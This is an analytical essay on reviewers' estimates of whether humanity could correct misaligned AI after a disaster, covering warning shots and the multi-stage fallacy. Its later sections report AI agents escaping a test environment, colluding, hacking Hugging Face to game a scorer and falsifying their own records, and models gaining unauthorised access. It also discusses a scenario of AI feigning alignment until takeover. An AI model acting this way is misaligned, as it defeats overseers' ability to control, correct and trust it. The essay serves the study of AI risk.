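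Yudkowsky and Soares give the American invasion of Iraq as an example of a strong response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew a government that had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and saw an opportunity. Politicians might similarly use a small AI disaster to ban the development of superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand. In 2021, Soares expected people to squander any warning. By 2025, he thought preparation might make one useful, though he and Yudkowsky gave no probability.

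The institute's statement *The Problem* similarly gives human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not intervene to halt development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines pandemics caused by AI, several military uses, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes it is quite plausible that no such event would lead to an adequate response. It counts a warning as a success only if it leads to effective action, so the chance of success is lower than the chance of a warning.

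### Too little time for warnings

Kokotajlo's pessimism has more to do with timing. According to the published summary of his review, he thought much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, or at least tends to go with them, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. For example, a warning might come too late or do too little harm to alarm anyone. He also expected society's response to be inadequate.

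Kokotajlo explained some of this in an exchange with Carlsmith under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought there was about a 60% chance that someone would build APS systems by 2035. In that case, he expected few warning shots, and was inclined to say there would be none. He thought important people and institutions would have had little time to take the risk seriously. Take-off would probably be fast, he argued, because developers who had just built a dangerous system could soon build a more dangerous one by making it larger. He also expected governments to be about as competent as they had recently been in handling Covid-19.

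Even if warnings came, he expected people to "simply patch over problems and maybe delay doom for a bit". He also expected the risk to become a partisan issue, with "lots of talking heads yelling at each other", and thought the right policies would be hard to find, let alone adopt.

Carlsmith guessed that there would be warning shots whether APS systems arrived before or after 2035. He also did not think that early arrival implied a fast take-off, because developers might build the first APS systems by scaling up existing kinds of AI and still be unable to get quickly to systems far better than humans at almost everything. He agreed that Covid-19 and the way it became political were instructive.

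The correction premise assumes that APS systems exist, but its probability still depends on when they arrive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that correction fails 99% of the time if APS systems arrive before 2035 and 60% of the time if they arrive later. Someone who thinks 90% of the relevant disasters would follow an early arrival should answer 95%, while someone who puts that share at 25% should answer 70%. The two could agree completely about governments and still differ by 25 percentage points. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, so he was mostly thinking about early arrivals.

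Kokotajlo also tried to show that Carlsmith's way of reasoning gives risk estimates that are too low. He applied it to nuclear winter, in which smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would cool the planet. By that reasoning, countries probably won't build enough weapons to cause one. If they do, near-accidents will make them careful, and if a bomb goes off anyway, leaders will probably calm things down. This argument could put the risk below 10%, but Kokotajlo thought the real risk had been higher and that the world had been lucky. He also considered nuclear winter much easier to prevent, because people readily believe that nuclear weapons are dangerous and will be harder to convince that a popular and profitable AI system is.

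Carlsmith said his estimate did not rest on such a general argument. Unlike most AI systems, nuclear weapons exist to destroy things, and the policy of threatening mutual destruction creates its own dangers. It was also uncertain whether a large nuclear war would put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter.

Another of Carlsmith's replies is more important for correction. He thought it highly questionable that a nuclear winter, though a terrible disaster, would permanently disempower nearly everyone. The close calls of the Cold War show that people will run terrible risks with a dangerous technology, which is a reason to raise the probability of the high-impact failure premise. They are much weaker evidence about whether survivors of a disaster could recover, because the world avoided the disaster.

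### Success every time

Lifland argued that to be safe, humanity has to reach a situation in which nobody deploys an AI system that disempowers it, and that stopping one dangerous system is not enough. He compared this to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for positions that will be hard to lose from. He thought Carlsmith's way of dividing up the argument led readers to ask whether a particular system or group of systems would take over, and so to give too little weight to the number of people who might build such a system.

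The following calculation shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Its figures are invented and come from neither Lifland nor Carlsmith. Suppose that misaligned AI systems make ten serious attempts to take power before 2070, that the attempts are independent, and that people correct each one with 95% probability. The chance that they correct all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is therefore about 40%, which happens to match Carlsmith's estimate for the whole premise. With 31 attempts, the chance rises to about 80%, which matches Lifland's estimate. Keeping it to 5% over ten attempts would require about a 99.5% chance of success on each attempt.

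Lifland's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the attempts are independent. People may learn from each attempt, and if the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves each time, the total over ten attempts is only about 10%. But the systems may also become more capable, and if the chance doubles each time instead, the total reaches 59% after four attempts. The argument is therefore much stronger if AI improves faster than people's ability to control it. A single failure might also leave a misaligned system with some power but not nearly all of it, in which case the correction premise would still be false.

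Lifland gave an example of a fairly stable situation that people might aim for. The major developers would agree to slow down, aligned AI systems less capable than APS systems would monitor for dangerous ones, and researchers would use the extra time to work on alignment, perhaps with the help of emulated human brains. The agreement and the monitoring would have to last until someone solved alignment, which could happen after the first disaster.

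Carlsmith agreed that it was important to ask whether humanity would reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that his draft could have made the need for this clearer. But he thought a good future in general was too broad a target, because he would then have to estimate the chances that humans misuse aligned AI, that the future turns out mediocre without any obvious catastrophe, and that something unrelated to AI destroys civilisation.

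Lifland accepted that other risks were outside the draft's scope. He answered that one can ask which situations are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are best. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement considerably. Both men thought people would have to do more than shut down the systems that caused the disaster, but they still differed by 40 percentage points on how likely people were to do so.

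### Kokotajlo and Lifland in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland later worked together on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and the AI systems pretend to be aligned until they have enough power to take over. People would get few warnings before a takeover of that kind and would have little chance to correct the systems afterward.

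Kokotajlo was still pessimistic in a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August 2026. He said that if companies kept racing and let each generation of AI build the next, they would most likely lose control at some point. He now thought superintelligence would probably arrive in about 2028. He noted that other people put the chance of losing control at only 10%, a risk he also found "pretty scary".

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours presents this as a demonstration of real-world loss of control. The attack did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, but it was much closer to the kind of warning shot Kokotajlo had doubted would happen than anything the reviewers could have pointed to in 2021.

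His forecasts became slightly more hopeful afterwards. According to the podcast's host, Kevin Frazier, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt the policy he recommends from 15% to 18%, and lowered his estimate of the chance that the race would simply continue from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies said that governments should be able to slow AI development. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

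This is some evidence against his prediction that warnings would do little good, though three percentage points is a small change. The new figures are also about what governments will do before a disaster, so Kokotajlo could become more hopeful about prevention without changing his estimate that correction would fail 95% of the time if prevention failed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes the policy he recommends, in a scenario where the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the podcast, Kokotajlo said that both countries would put new AI research and training in data centres whose work is made public. Inspectors from several countries would work at each site. If someone trained a system in a dangerous way, outsiders could notice and object in time to stop it.

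That would address part of Lifland's worry, because it would be harder to build a dangerous system unnoticed. But the plan would also help more companies in more countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single company or government has too much power. More leading companies could mean more attempts for people to correct, and the plan relies on openness to make each attempt easier to catch.

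Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, report that the plan's authors gave it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan happened. This is far below his 95% for the correction premise, but it mostly applies to a world that has avoided the disaster the premise assumes.

### Wallace and Anonymous 1

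The next table combines the answers on premises 4 and 5, as the earlier table did for Levinstein, Tarsney and Nanda. Its figures apply if the first three premises are true, and those for Soares are based on his quick estimates.

| | No trillion-dollar disaster | Disaster, but no permanent disempowerment | Disaster, then permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
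| Lifland | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| Wallace | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |

Wallace's figures are almost the same as Lifland's, but he was much less worried overall because he thought the first three premises were unlikely to all be true. His answers on those premises multiply to 2.4%, compared with 44% for Lifland's.

The published summary of Wallace's review does not explain his 75%, but the other views it reports suggest a possible reason. He suspected that nobody could build APS systems without coming to understand their goals and motivations, and he doubted that developers would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. If he was right, people who could build these systems would also know a lot about aligning them. But his estimate for the correction premise had to assume that alignment is hard. In that case, his main reason for optimism would be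 wrong, and developers would have built powerful systems that they did not understand. He may therefore have doubted that they could fix them.

Anonymous 1, the software engineer, thought that warning shots and feedback would prevent large disasters, and gave the earlier premise of high-impact failure only 10%. They also objected to Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, because almost anyone can emit greenhouse gases but far fewer people will be able to build APS systems. A small number of developers would presumably be easier to regulate and would make fewer of the repeated attempts that Lifland's argument depends on.

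The summary does not explain their 90% estimate that correction would fail either. They may have seen a trillion-dollar disaster as proof that feedback had failed. If feedback works in nine futures out of ten and prevents every large disaster there, all the large disasters happen in the tenth, where people have shown that they cannot learn from their mistakes. Someone who believed this could be very hopeful about society's ability to correct AI and still answer 90%.

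Their combined figures support that reading. Assuming the first three premises, Anonymous 1 put the chance of a disaster that leads to permanent disempowerment at 9%. Aschenbrenner's answers imply 13%, although he argued at the greatest length that people would cope.

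## How wording and conditioning changed the numbers

Anonymous 1 gave 90% on the correction premise and Aschenbrenner gave 20%, yet their combined figures for premises 4 and 5 are close. To answer the correction premise, both had to assume a disaster that Aschenbrenner thought likely and Anonymous 1 thought unlikely. Multiplying each reviewer's answers to the two premises gives an estimate that no longer assumes the disaster happens. The next table does this for Carlsmith and all twelve reviewers, again assuming premises 1 to 3.

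| | Premise 5 alone | Premises 4 and 5 together |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 86% |
| Lifland | 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 75% | 71% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 40% |
| Nanda | 64% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 26% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 9% |
| Anonymous 2 | far below 1% | below 1% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.15% |

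On the correction premise alone, eight of the twelve reviewers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith, and the reviewers' median was 57%. In the combined figures, six reviewers are above him and six below, and the reviewers' median is 30%, close to his 26%. As a group, they disagreed with him about takeover much less than their answers on correction suggest.

Combining the two premises widens the spread, however. Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the answers run from 20% to 95% on the correction premise and from 9% to 90% on the two premises together. In odds, the gap between the lowest and highest answers grows from 76-fold to about 94-fold. Soares, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wallace gave high answers to both premises, so multiplying their answers moves them further from everyone else. The split between the premises mostly affects which reviewers look optimistic. Anonymous 1, for example, drops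 from third most pessimistic to tenth.

### Counting the disasters

The less likely someone thinks a disaster is, the worse they expect the world to be if one happens. Suppose two people agree that AI permanently disempowers humanity in nine of every 100 futures where the first three premises hold. One expects a trillion-dollar disaster in ten of those 100 futures and should answer 90% on the correction premise. The other expects one in 60 of them and should answer 15%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about whether people prevent the damage in the other 50 futures or recover from it afterwards.

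A reviewer who expects many disasters but few takeovers must also expect humanity to recover from many of those disasters. Reviewers can therefore give a low estimate on the correction premise because they doubt that disasters will be prevented.

The choice of a trillion dollars as the threshold has a similar effect. Suppose 60 futures in 100 contain a disaster costing over one trillion dollars, 30 contain one costing over ten trillion, and 15 end in takeover. The probability of the correction premise is then 25% (15 of 60) with the lower threshold and 50% (15 of 30) with the higher one, with no change in what AI or governments do. These figures are invented, but any increase in the threshold would push the probability up, as long as every takeover is costly enough to pass it.

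Garfinkel had trouble separating premises 4 and 5, partly because he was unsure how to picture a trillion dollars of AI damage. It could be a financial crash, a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, a policy that slows economic growth, or the collapse of a very valuable company. Some of these would require much more frightening misalignment than others. He said he would rather skip premise 4 and estimate the probability of permanent disempowerment directly.

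Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous and added his own example, in which AI systems build a separate economy, prosper, and expand into space much faster than humans do. They outgrow human institutions without damaging anything. Premise 4 would then be false, so his calculation would exclude the case even if humans ended up with almost no power. He evidently thought such cases were unusual, because he told Soares that basically any story of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI implies a trillion dollars of damage.

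Skipping premise 4 would give cleaner estimates of takeover but hide what people expect to happen after a disaster. Someone who answers 15% to the merged question might expect many disasters and good recoveries, or few disasters and no recoveries. A government deciding whether to spend money preventing the first disaster or preparing to respond to it would want to know which of the two that person expects.

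### Which outcomes count as disempowerment

Aschenbrenner answered a narrower question than the one on the form. Next to his 20%, he wrote that he was "mostly counting only disempowerment that is catastrophic", which left out most cases of what he called subtle misalignment. His example was an AI system that pursues economic growth and understands properly what growth is, but neglects opera because it does not see the value of culture. He compared this to a political party one dislikes winning power. He then gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

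He excluded the mild outcomes from premise 5 and then treated half of what was left as not catastrophic. He may have discounted twice for the same thing, depending on which of his two reasons he based the 50% on. The first was that people would fight a badly misaligned system and probably win, so the systems that do take over would tend to be the mild ones. Using that reason would count the mild cases twice if he had already excluded them. The second was that AI systems might have values as good as ours or better. Evolution is a crude process and still produced human morality, so training might produce something comparable. He thought this alone justified halving the probability, and the 50% is consistent if he based it on this second reason.

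Carlsmith rejected that reason. He did not think that training a system to maximise clicks on a website would give it anything like human morality. This disagreement concerns premise 6, while Aschenbrenner's narrower reading has a larger effect on premise 5. Aschenbrenner believed that most futures in which AI takes over involve subtle misalignment. If his 20% covers only the catastrophic minority of those futures, including the rest would raise it above 40%, which is higher than Carlsmith's figure.

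Aschenbrenner probably didn't intend that. He wrote "mostly", and he complained that Carlsmith's framework fitted his views less well from this step onwards. People who are relaxed about an AI system taking over may also have chosen to let it, and Carlsmith does not count a deliberate and well-informed transfer of power. Still, the difference between 20% and 40% is small enough that it could come entirely from the two men counting different things. Counting more subtle cases would not need to change Aschenbrenner's overall estimate, because he said he would then lower his answer on premise 6. For example, 40% followed by 25% gives the same 10% as 20% followed by 50%.

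Garfinkel described another borderline case, a system that acts as if it cares about human welfare and inequality but resists being shut down or modified. He compared it to a dictator who is good in most ways but committed to staying in power. He was unsure whether such a system would disempower humanity if the median person kept about as much freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say it would not, provided humans could still direct a great deal of resources as they wished.

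Carlsmith's working test was that humans would have "very little resource-weighted influence over the future" compared with what was possible. This can be very different from how much control people have over their own lives. If humans lived safely and comfortably on Earth while misaligned systems took the rest of the solar system and everything beyond it, people might notice little change, but they would have lost nearly all the resources humanity could have used. Two reviewers who both expected this future could give opposite answers on the correction premise.

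Definitions also complicated the superforecasters' answers. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reports that he averaged two sets of numbers from one forecaster, who had answered separately for two definitions of "strategic awareness". The original data listed another forecaster as answering 0.01% to several questions, but Carlsmith thought that person's written review called for other entries, including "No answer" and "Less than .5%".

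Anonymous 2 may have misread premise 6, which may also have lowered their overall estimate of below 0.001%. Replacing only that answer with Carlsmith's 95% would allow a total of up to about 0.5%, though probably much less, because they put the probability of the correction premise far below 1%.

### The multi-stage fallacy

Soares suspected that the multi-stage fallacy had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. If someone splits a claim into six steps and gives each a moderate-sounding 50%, the result is:

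(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

With three steps it is 1/8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. Yudkowsky had named the fallacy. As an example from outside AI, Soares cited a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and put his chances at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which alone cannot prove the forecast wrong, but the stages were clearly related, since a candidate popular enough to survive the first few would probably survive the rest.

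Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result if each one takes full account of the earlier steps. If a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the chance of six heads in a row is one half, because after the first head the other five are certain. Someone who assigns 50% to every flip gets 1/64. Soares argued that, in the same way, a world where the first few premises come true probably has some underlying cause that makes the later ones likely too, so the later probabilities should be much closer to 100% than most people are willing to write.

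Lifland expected the same reluctance to affect the correction premise in particular. Failure may be very likely because humanity would have to stop every dangerous system, but an estimate like 95% feels overconfident, so people give a lower one.

Carlsmith had also restated his premises as ways for things to go well, to offset any feeling that a low probability is the more careful answer. Soares replied that this doesn't address the fallacy. If any one of six things would save humanity, and each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 63/64. He suggested trying an argument in which survival needs several things at once, such as at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers were illustrative and not his own.

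Carlsmith found the example helpful, but pointed out that people might survive without all three. If they had even a 30% chance in those cases, and were certain to survive with all three, the total would be:

0.225 + (0.775 × 0.3) ≈ 46%

The probability of survival doubles because the list left out some ways to survive. Soares had made the same complaint about Carlsmith's list of steps to catastrophe.

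Carlsmith's main answer was that some arguments do need many things to be true. His example was a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought anyone judging that prediction should split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. The skill, in his view, was to divide an argument where it naturally divides and to make any common cause a premise of its own. In Trump's case, one could estimate directly how likely he was to be a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a fast or concentrated take-off and general incompetence in society as possible common causes. But he saw little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when APS systems arrive or how well society responds, so some of his premises may be closer to independent than to sharing a single cause.

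The same argument continues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a criticism of the blogger who writes under that name. The blogger replies that people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply probabilities when an argument needs several things to be true. He says he assumed the earlier steps had failed and still thought it far from certain that everyone would die, even with misaligned AI agents and no warning shots. Fully conditioning on the earlier premises need not bring the correction premise close to 100%.

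Reluctance to give extreme answers can also make a risk estimate too high. If someone believes five premises at 90% and the sixth at 1%, the product is 0.6%. If they soften these to 80% and 10%, the product is 3.3%, more than five times as large. Thorstad was willing to give the correction premise 0.5%, but a more hesitant sceptic might have written 5%.

A commenter on Carlsmith's collection of reviews argued that very low answers need more justification than very high ones, because giving a premise 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, and nobody would object to that. One could always add another condition, such as the universe not having ended through some accident of physics, and ten of these at a cautious 99% each would cut any estimate by about a tenth. This is a fair warning against being too cautious about high numbers, but it gives no reason to think that 95% is right for the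 correction premise, which is a substantive claim.

### Testing the fallacy on the answers

Carlsmith's three-premise version also gave about 5%. If the number of steps had determined his answer, the shorter version should have given a figure about eight times as high. He may have adjusted one version to agree with the other, so this is only modest evidence in his favour. Soares's answers fit his theory slightly better, because his six premises gave a lower total than his three, but the difference is small.

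The reviewers' overall estimates are of little use as an independent check. For nine of the eleven reviewers whose answers can be multiplied, the stated total is close to the product, which suggests that most of them got it by multiplying. The exceptions are Soares and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. In the comments on the reviews, he attributed his greater pessimism to reasons connected with the multi-stage fallacy.

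Very little of Kokotajlo's gap can come from the correction premise, because raising his 95% to 100% would increase the product only from 44% to 46%. To close the gap, he would have to raise other answers, such as his 75% for the difficulty of alignment, or include catastrophes that do not follow the six steps.

Garfinkel's estimate is a better test because he did not correct his total at the time. His answers multiplied to 0.4%, and he later commented that he was surprised by how small this was and would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He was open to the idea that so many steps had biased his estimate downwards, even if the argument needs all of them. Carlsmith agreed this was possible and said he was thinking about how to deal with it.

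A rise from 0.4% to 2% is a factor of five. If Garfinkel spread it equally over premises 3, 4 and 5, each would rise by a factor of about 1.7, and his estimate that correction would fail would go from 30% to 51%. He might equally have put most of the increase into his 15% for alignment difficulty and left the 30% unchanged. Adjusting for the fallacy, if he committed it, could therefore move his estimate from below Carlsmith's 40% to above it.

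Good Judgment asked the superforecasters about the fallacy directly. It explained that people might fail to assume all the earlier premises or might avoid suitably extreme probabilities. It then asked whether the product of each forecaster's answers differed much from the estimate they would have given without the steps, and in which direction. The group's final median for the overall risk (1%) was about five times the product of its medians for the six premises (0.2%). At least one forecaster's overall estimate almost exactly matched the product of their answers for the six premises. This person gave 0.1% for each of the last two premises and 0.000009% for the overall risk.

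The group's gap is in the direction Soares would expect, but medians can produce such a gap without any forecaster making a mistake. For example, three forecasters might assign two premises probabilities of 20% and 100%, 100% and 20%, and 10% and 10%. The products of their answers are 20%, 20% and 1%, with a median of 20%. The median for each premise is also 20%, but multiplying those two medians gives 4%, one-fifth of the median product.

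The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six medians. The later deadline accounts for some of the difference, and the shorter set was about general intelligence rather than APS systems. The same group gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, twice its figure for general intelligence, and Carlsmith was not sure the difference in definitions justified so large a gap.

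Even if the whole difference between 0.2% and 1% came from the correction premise, the superforecasters' 5% would rise only to about 24%, still well below the estimates of Carlsmith and most of the reviewers.

Another pattern in the reviewers' answers may be a sign of incomplete conditioning. Six reviewers gave more than 50% to premise 3, that aligned systems are much harder to build, and they averaged 79% on the correction premise. The five who gave premise 3 50% or less averaged 35%. (Anonymous 2 gave no figure for premise 3.) Reviewers were supposed to assume that alignment is hard when estimating the correction premise, but some may have let their doubts about that lower their estimates.

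"Much harder" could mean anything from an extra year of work to a problem that nobody solves this century. A reviewer who thinks alignment is probably easy, but has to assume otherwise, may imagine the milder end of that range, while one who was already sure it was hard will imagine something worse. Both could follow the instructions and still give very different answers, because people are much more likely to recover from a disaster if they need only another year of research afterward.

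## Whether people could still stop misaligned AI after a disaster

An AI disaster could end in permanent disempowerment either because nobody can stop the systems responsible or because people can stop them but fail to. A simple model separates these two possibilities. Neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers proposed it, and the values below only illustrate what their answers would require.

Let b be the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster leaves people able to recover, meaning that governments, companies or armies could do something that would work. Let r be the chance that, if they are able to recover, they actually do so, and for good. Then:

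Correction premise = 1 − (b × r)

Aschenbrenner's 20% requires b × r to be 80%, so b and r must each be at least 80%. Carlsmith's 40% would follow from 75% and 80%, for example. Soares's 95% requires a product of 5%, which very different beliefs could produce. He could think that people would almost never get a chance to recover but would always take it (5% and 100%), or that both probabilities are fairly low (20% and 25%). A low estimate therefore requires confidence in both people's abilities and their conduct, while doubt about either one can lead to a high estimate.

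The model leaves out how b changes with time. A system that people could switch off on Monday may have copied itself to thousands of computers by Friday, so people who hesitate can lose the ability to stop it. The model also uses r to cover everything after the first recovery, including the later attempts to take power that worried Lifland. It assumes that power-seeking always ends in near-total disempowerment unless people correct it. If some systems want only limited power, as Thorstad suggests they might, the formula gives too high a probability.

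### Where the reviewers differ on b

Most of the disagreement about b concerns three questions, and the table shows which way each person's views point.

| Question | Views that raise b | Views that lower b |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does AI capability rise? | Aschenbrenner expected years of experience with other AI first, and Carlsmith expected weaker systems to fail first | Soares expected AI to pass quickly through the range where disasters are survivable, and Kokotajlo expected a fast take-off |
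| Would rival AI systems check one another? | Aschenbrenner expected competition to contain a rogue system | Carlsmith thought rivals could check one another and still leave humans behind |
| Would defenders keep an edge? | Aschenbrenner expected strong cyber-defence AI, and Levinstein wanted more attention to human advantages besides intelligence | Carlsmith thought attackers might have the advantage, and Soares counted unlimited hacking among the abilities that make a takeover possible |

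There is now some evidence on all three questions, but none of it comes from an event that did anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who puts b at 90% and someone who puts it at 10% would both expect society to survive a break-in at one technology company, so society's survival doesn't help to decide between the two estimates.

The way the AI systems behaved can be more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pessimists would have given some behaviour a 60% chance and optimists 30%. An undecided person who sees it should move from even odds to 2:1 in favour of the pessimists, or from 50% to 67%, but one such observation cannot justify a move from Aschenbrenner's 20% to Soares's 95%.

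### AI systems acting together

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what large numbers of AI agents may do together without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026), reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

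OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, to test their hacking ability. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

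The agents in July did not start out with a plan to deceive people together, though Aschenbrenner had thought AI systems would need to collaborate from the beginning to do so. They had a problem in common, found one another and soon divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others, and the group achieved things none could have achieved alone.

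This is fairly strong evidence that AI agents can start to cooperate against their operators' wishes without anyone arranging it. It is much weaker evidence about rivals such as the American and Chinese militaries, because one company ran all of these agents and the same trick would have helped many of them. The incident therefore lowers b somewhat and favours Carlsmith's 40% over Aschenbrenner's 20%. Carlsmith's argument did not depend on cooperation, so the incident gives him an extra reason for concern.

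Some details support Aschenbrenner. Conspiracies among many agents leave a lot of evidence, and here the investigators had tens of thousands of messages to read. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and declined to take part. But Aschenbrenner's argument requires some systems to expose others, which goes further than refusing to join them.

The evidence was also difficult to use. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators did not know why so many had ended at once, so the incident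 is not a clear example of people noticing a group of rogue agents and stopping it. The investigation also took weeks, and people responding to a disaster might have only hours.

Other developers have had similar problems. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents fit Carlsmith's view that systems from different companies may go wrong for the same reason.

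The four cases also shared a more ordinary cause. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and a setup error had connected the models to the internet even though they had been told they were in a simulation. That makes the cases weaker evidence of misalignment. For b, the delay in finding one of them is more worrying. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. People cannot correct a problem they have not noticed, although a trillion-dollar disaster would at least make them start looking.

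### Computer security

Aschenbrenner's hopes for cyber defence look less realistic after a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike the institute's earlier test networks, no deliberately planted weak points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

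Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing and building the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

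The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not have done the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Aschenbrenner had imagined networks with advanced AI defenders. Zero Energy had none, so the test does not directly contradict him, but it does show that a careful design is not enough by itself.

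Defenders can use the same models. If an attacker can find a way into a network for $168, its owner can pay about as much to find the weakness first. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which UK officials used advanced AI to search government code for unknown flaws and deal with them. But owners have to repair each flaw on every machine that has it, while an attacker may need only one machine that they missed. Some owners, such as a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment, may have no way to repair a flaw they know about.

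In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith called computer security "pretty non-great" and pointed to work by Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on how the balance between attack and defence scales. Zero Energy supports Carlsmith's suspicion that attackers might have the advantage, at least until defenders catch up. Soares assumed that a dangerous system could hack almost anything, and Zero Energy also makes that assumption less far-fetched than it was in 2021.

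Still, this is only moderate evidence for a lower b. Breaking into a network that nobody is watching is easier than keeping control of it when its owners know about the intruder and can unplug the machines. After a trillion dollars of damage, many owners would be willing to unplug them. But by then the systems behind the disaster might control thousands of networks, and the test doesn't show how well people would cope with so many at once.

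### The pace of progress

The institute has also tried to measure how quickly these abilities are growing. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for security tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, at 80% reliability, and newer models then exceeded that trend.

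A time horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold. A developer or AI system three months ahead of everyone else would have a time horizon about 30% longer at the slower rate and about 56% longer at the faster one. The faster pace fits Kokotajlo's expectations better than Aschenbrenner's.

Soares's argument depends on sudden jumps in ability as well as on speed. The results on Zero Energy look like such a jump, since one model never succeeded and its successors never failed. But a test that counts only complete success can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and one failure ends it:

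- With 90% reliability at each step, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.9³²).
- With 99% reliability at each step, it succeeds about 72% of the time (0.99³²).

Real agents can often retry a step, so this exaggerates the effect. The number 32 comes from an earlier test network, The Last Ones, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It finished in only 3 of its 10 attempts, but completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

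Tests with several levels of difficulty also show a more gradual rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite".

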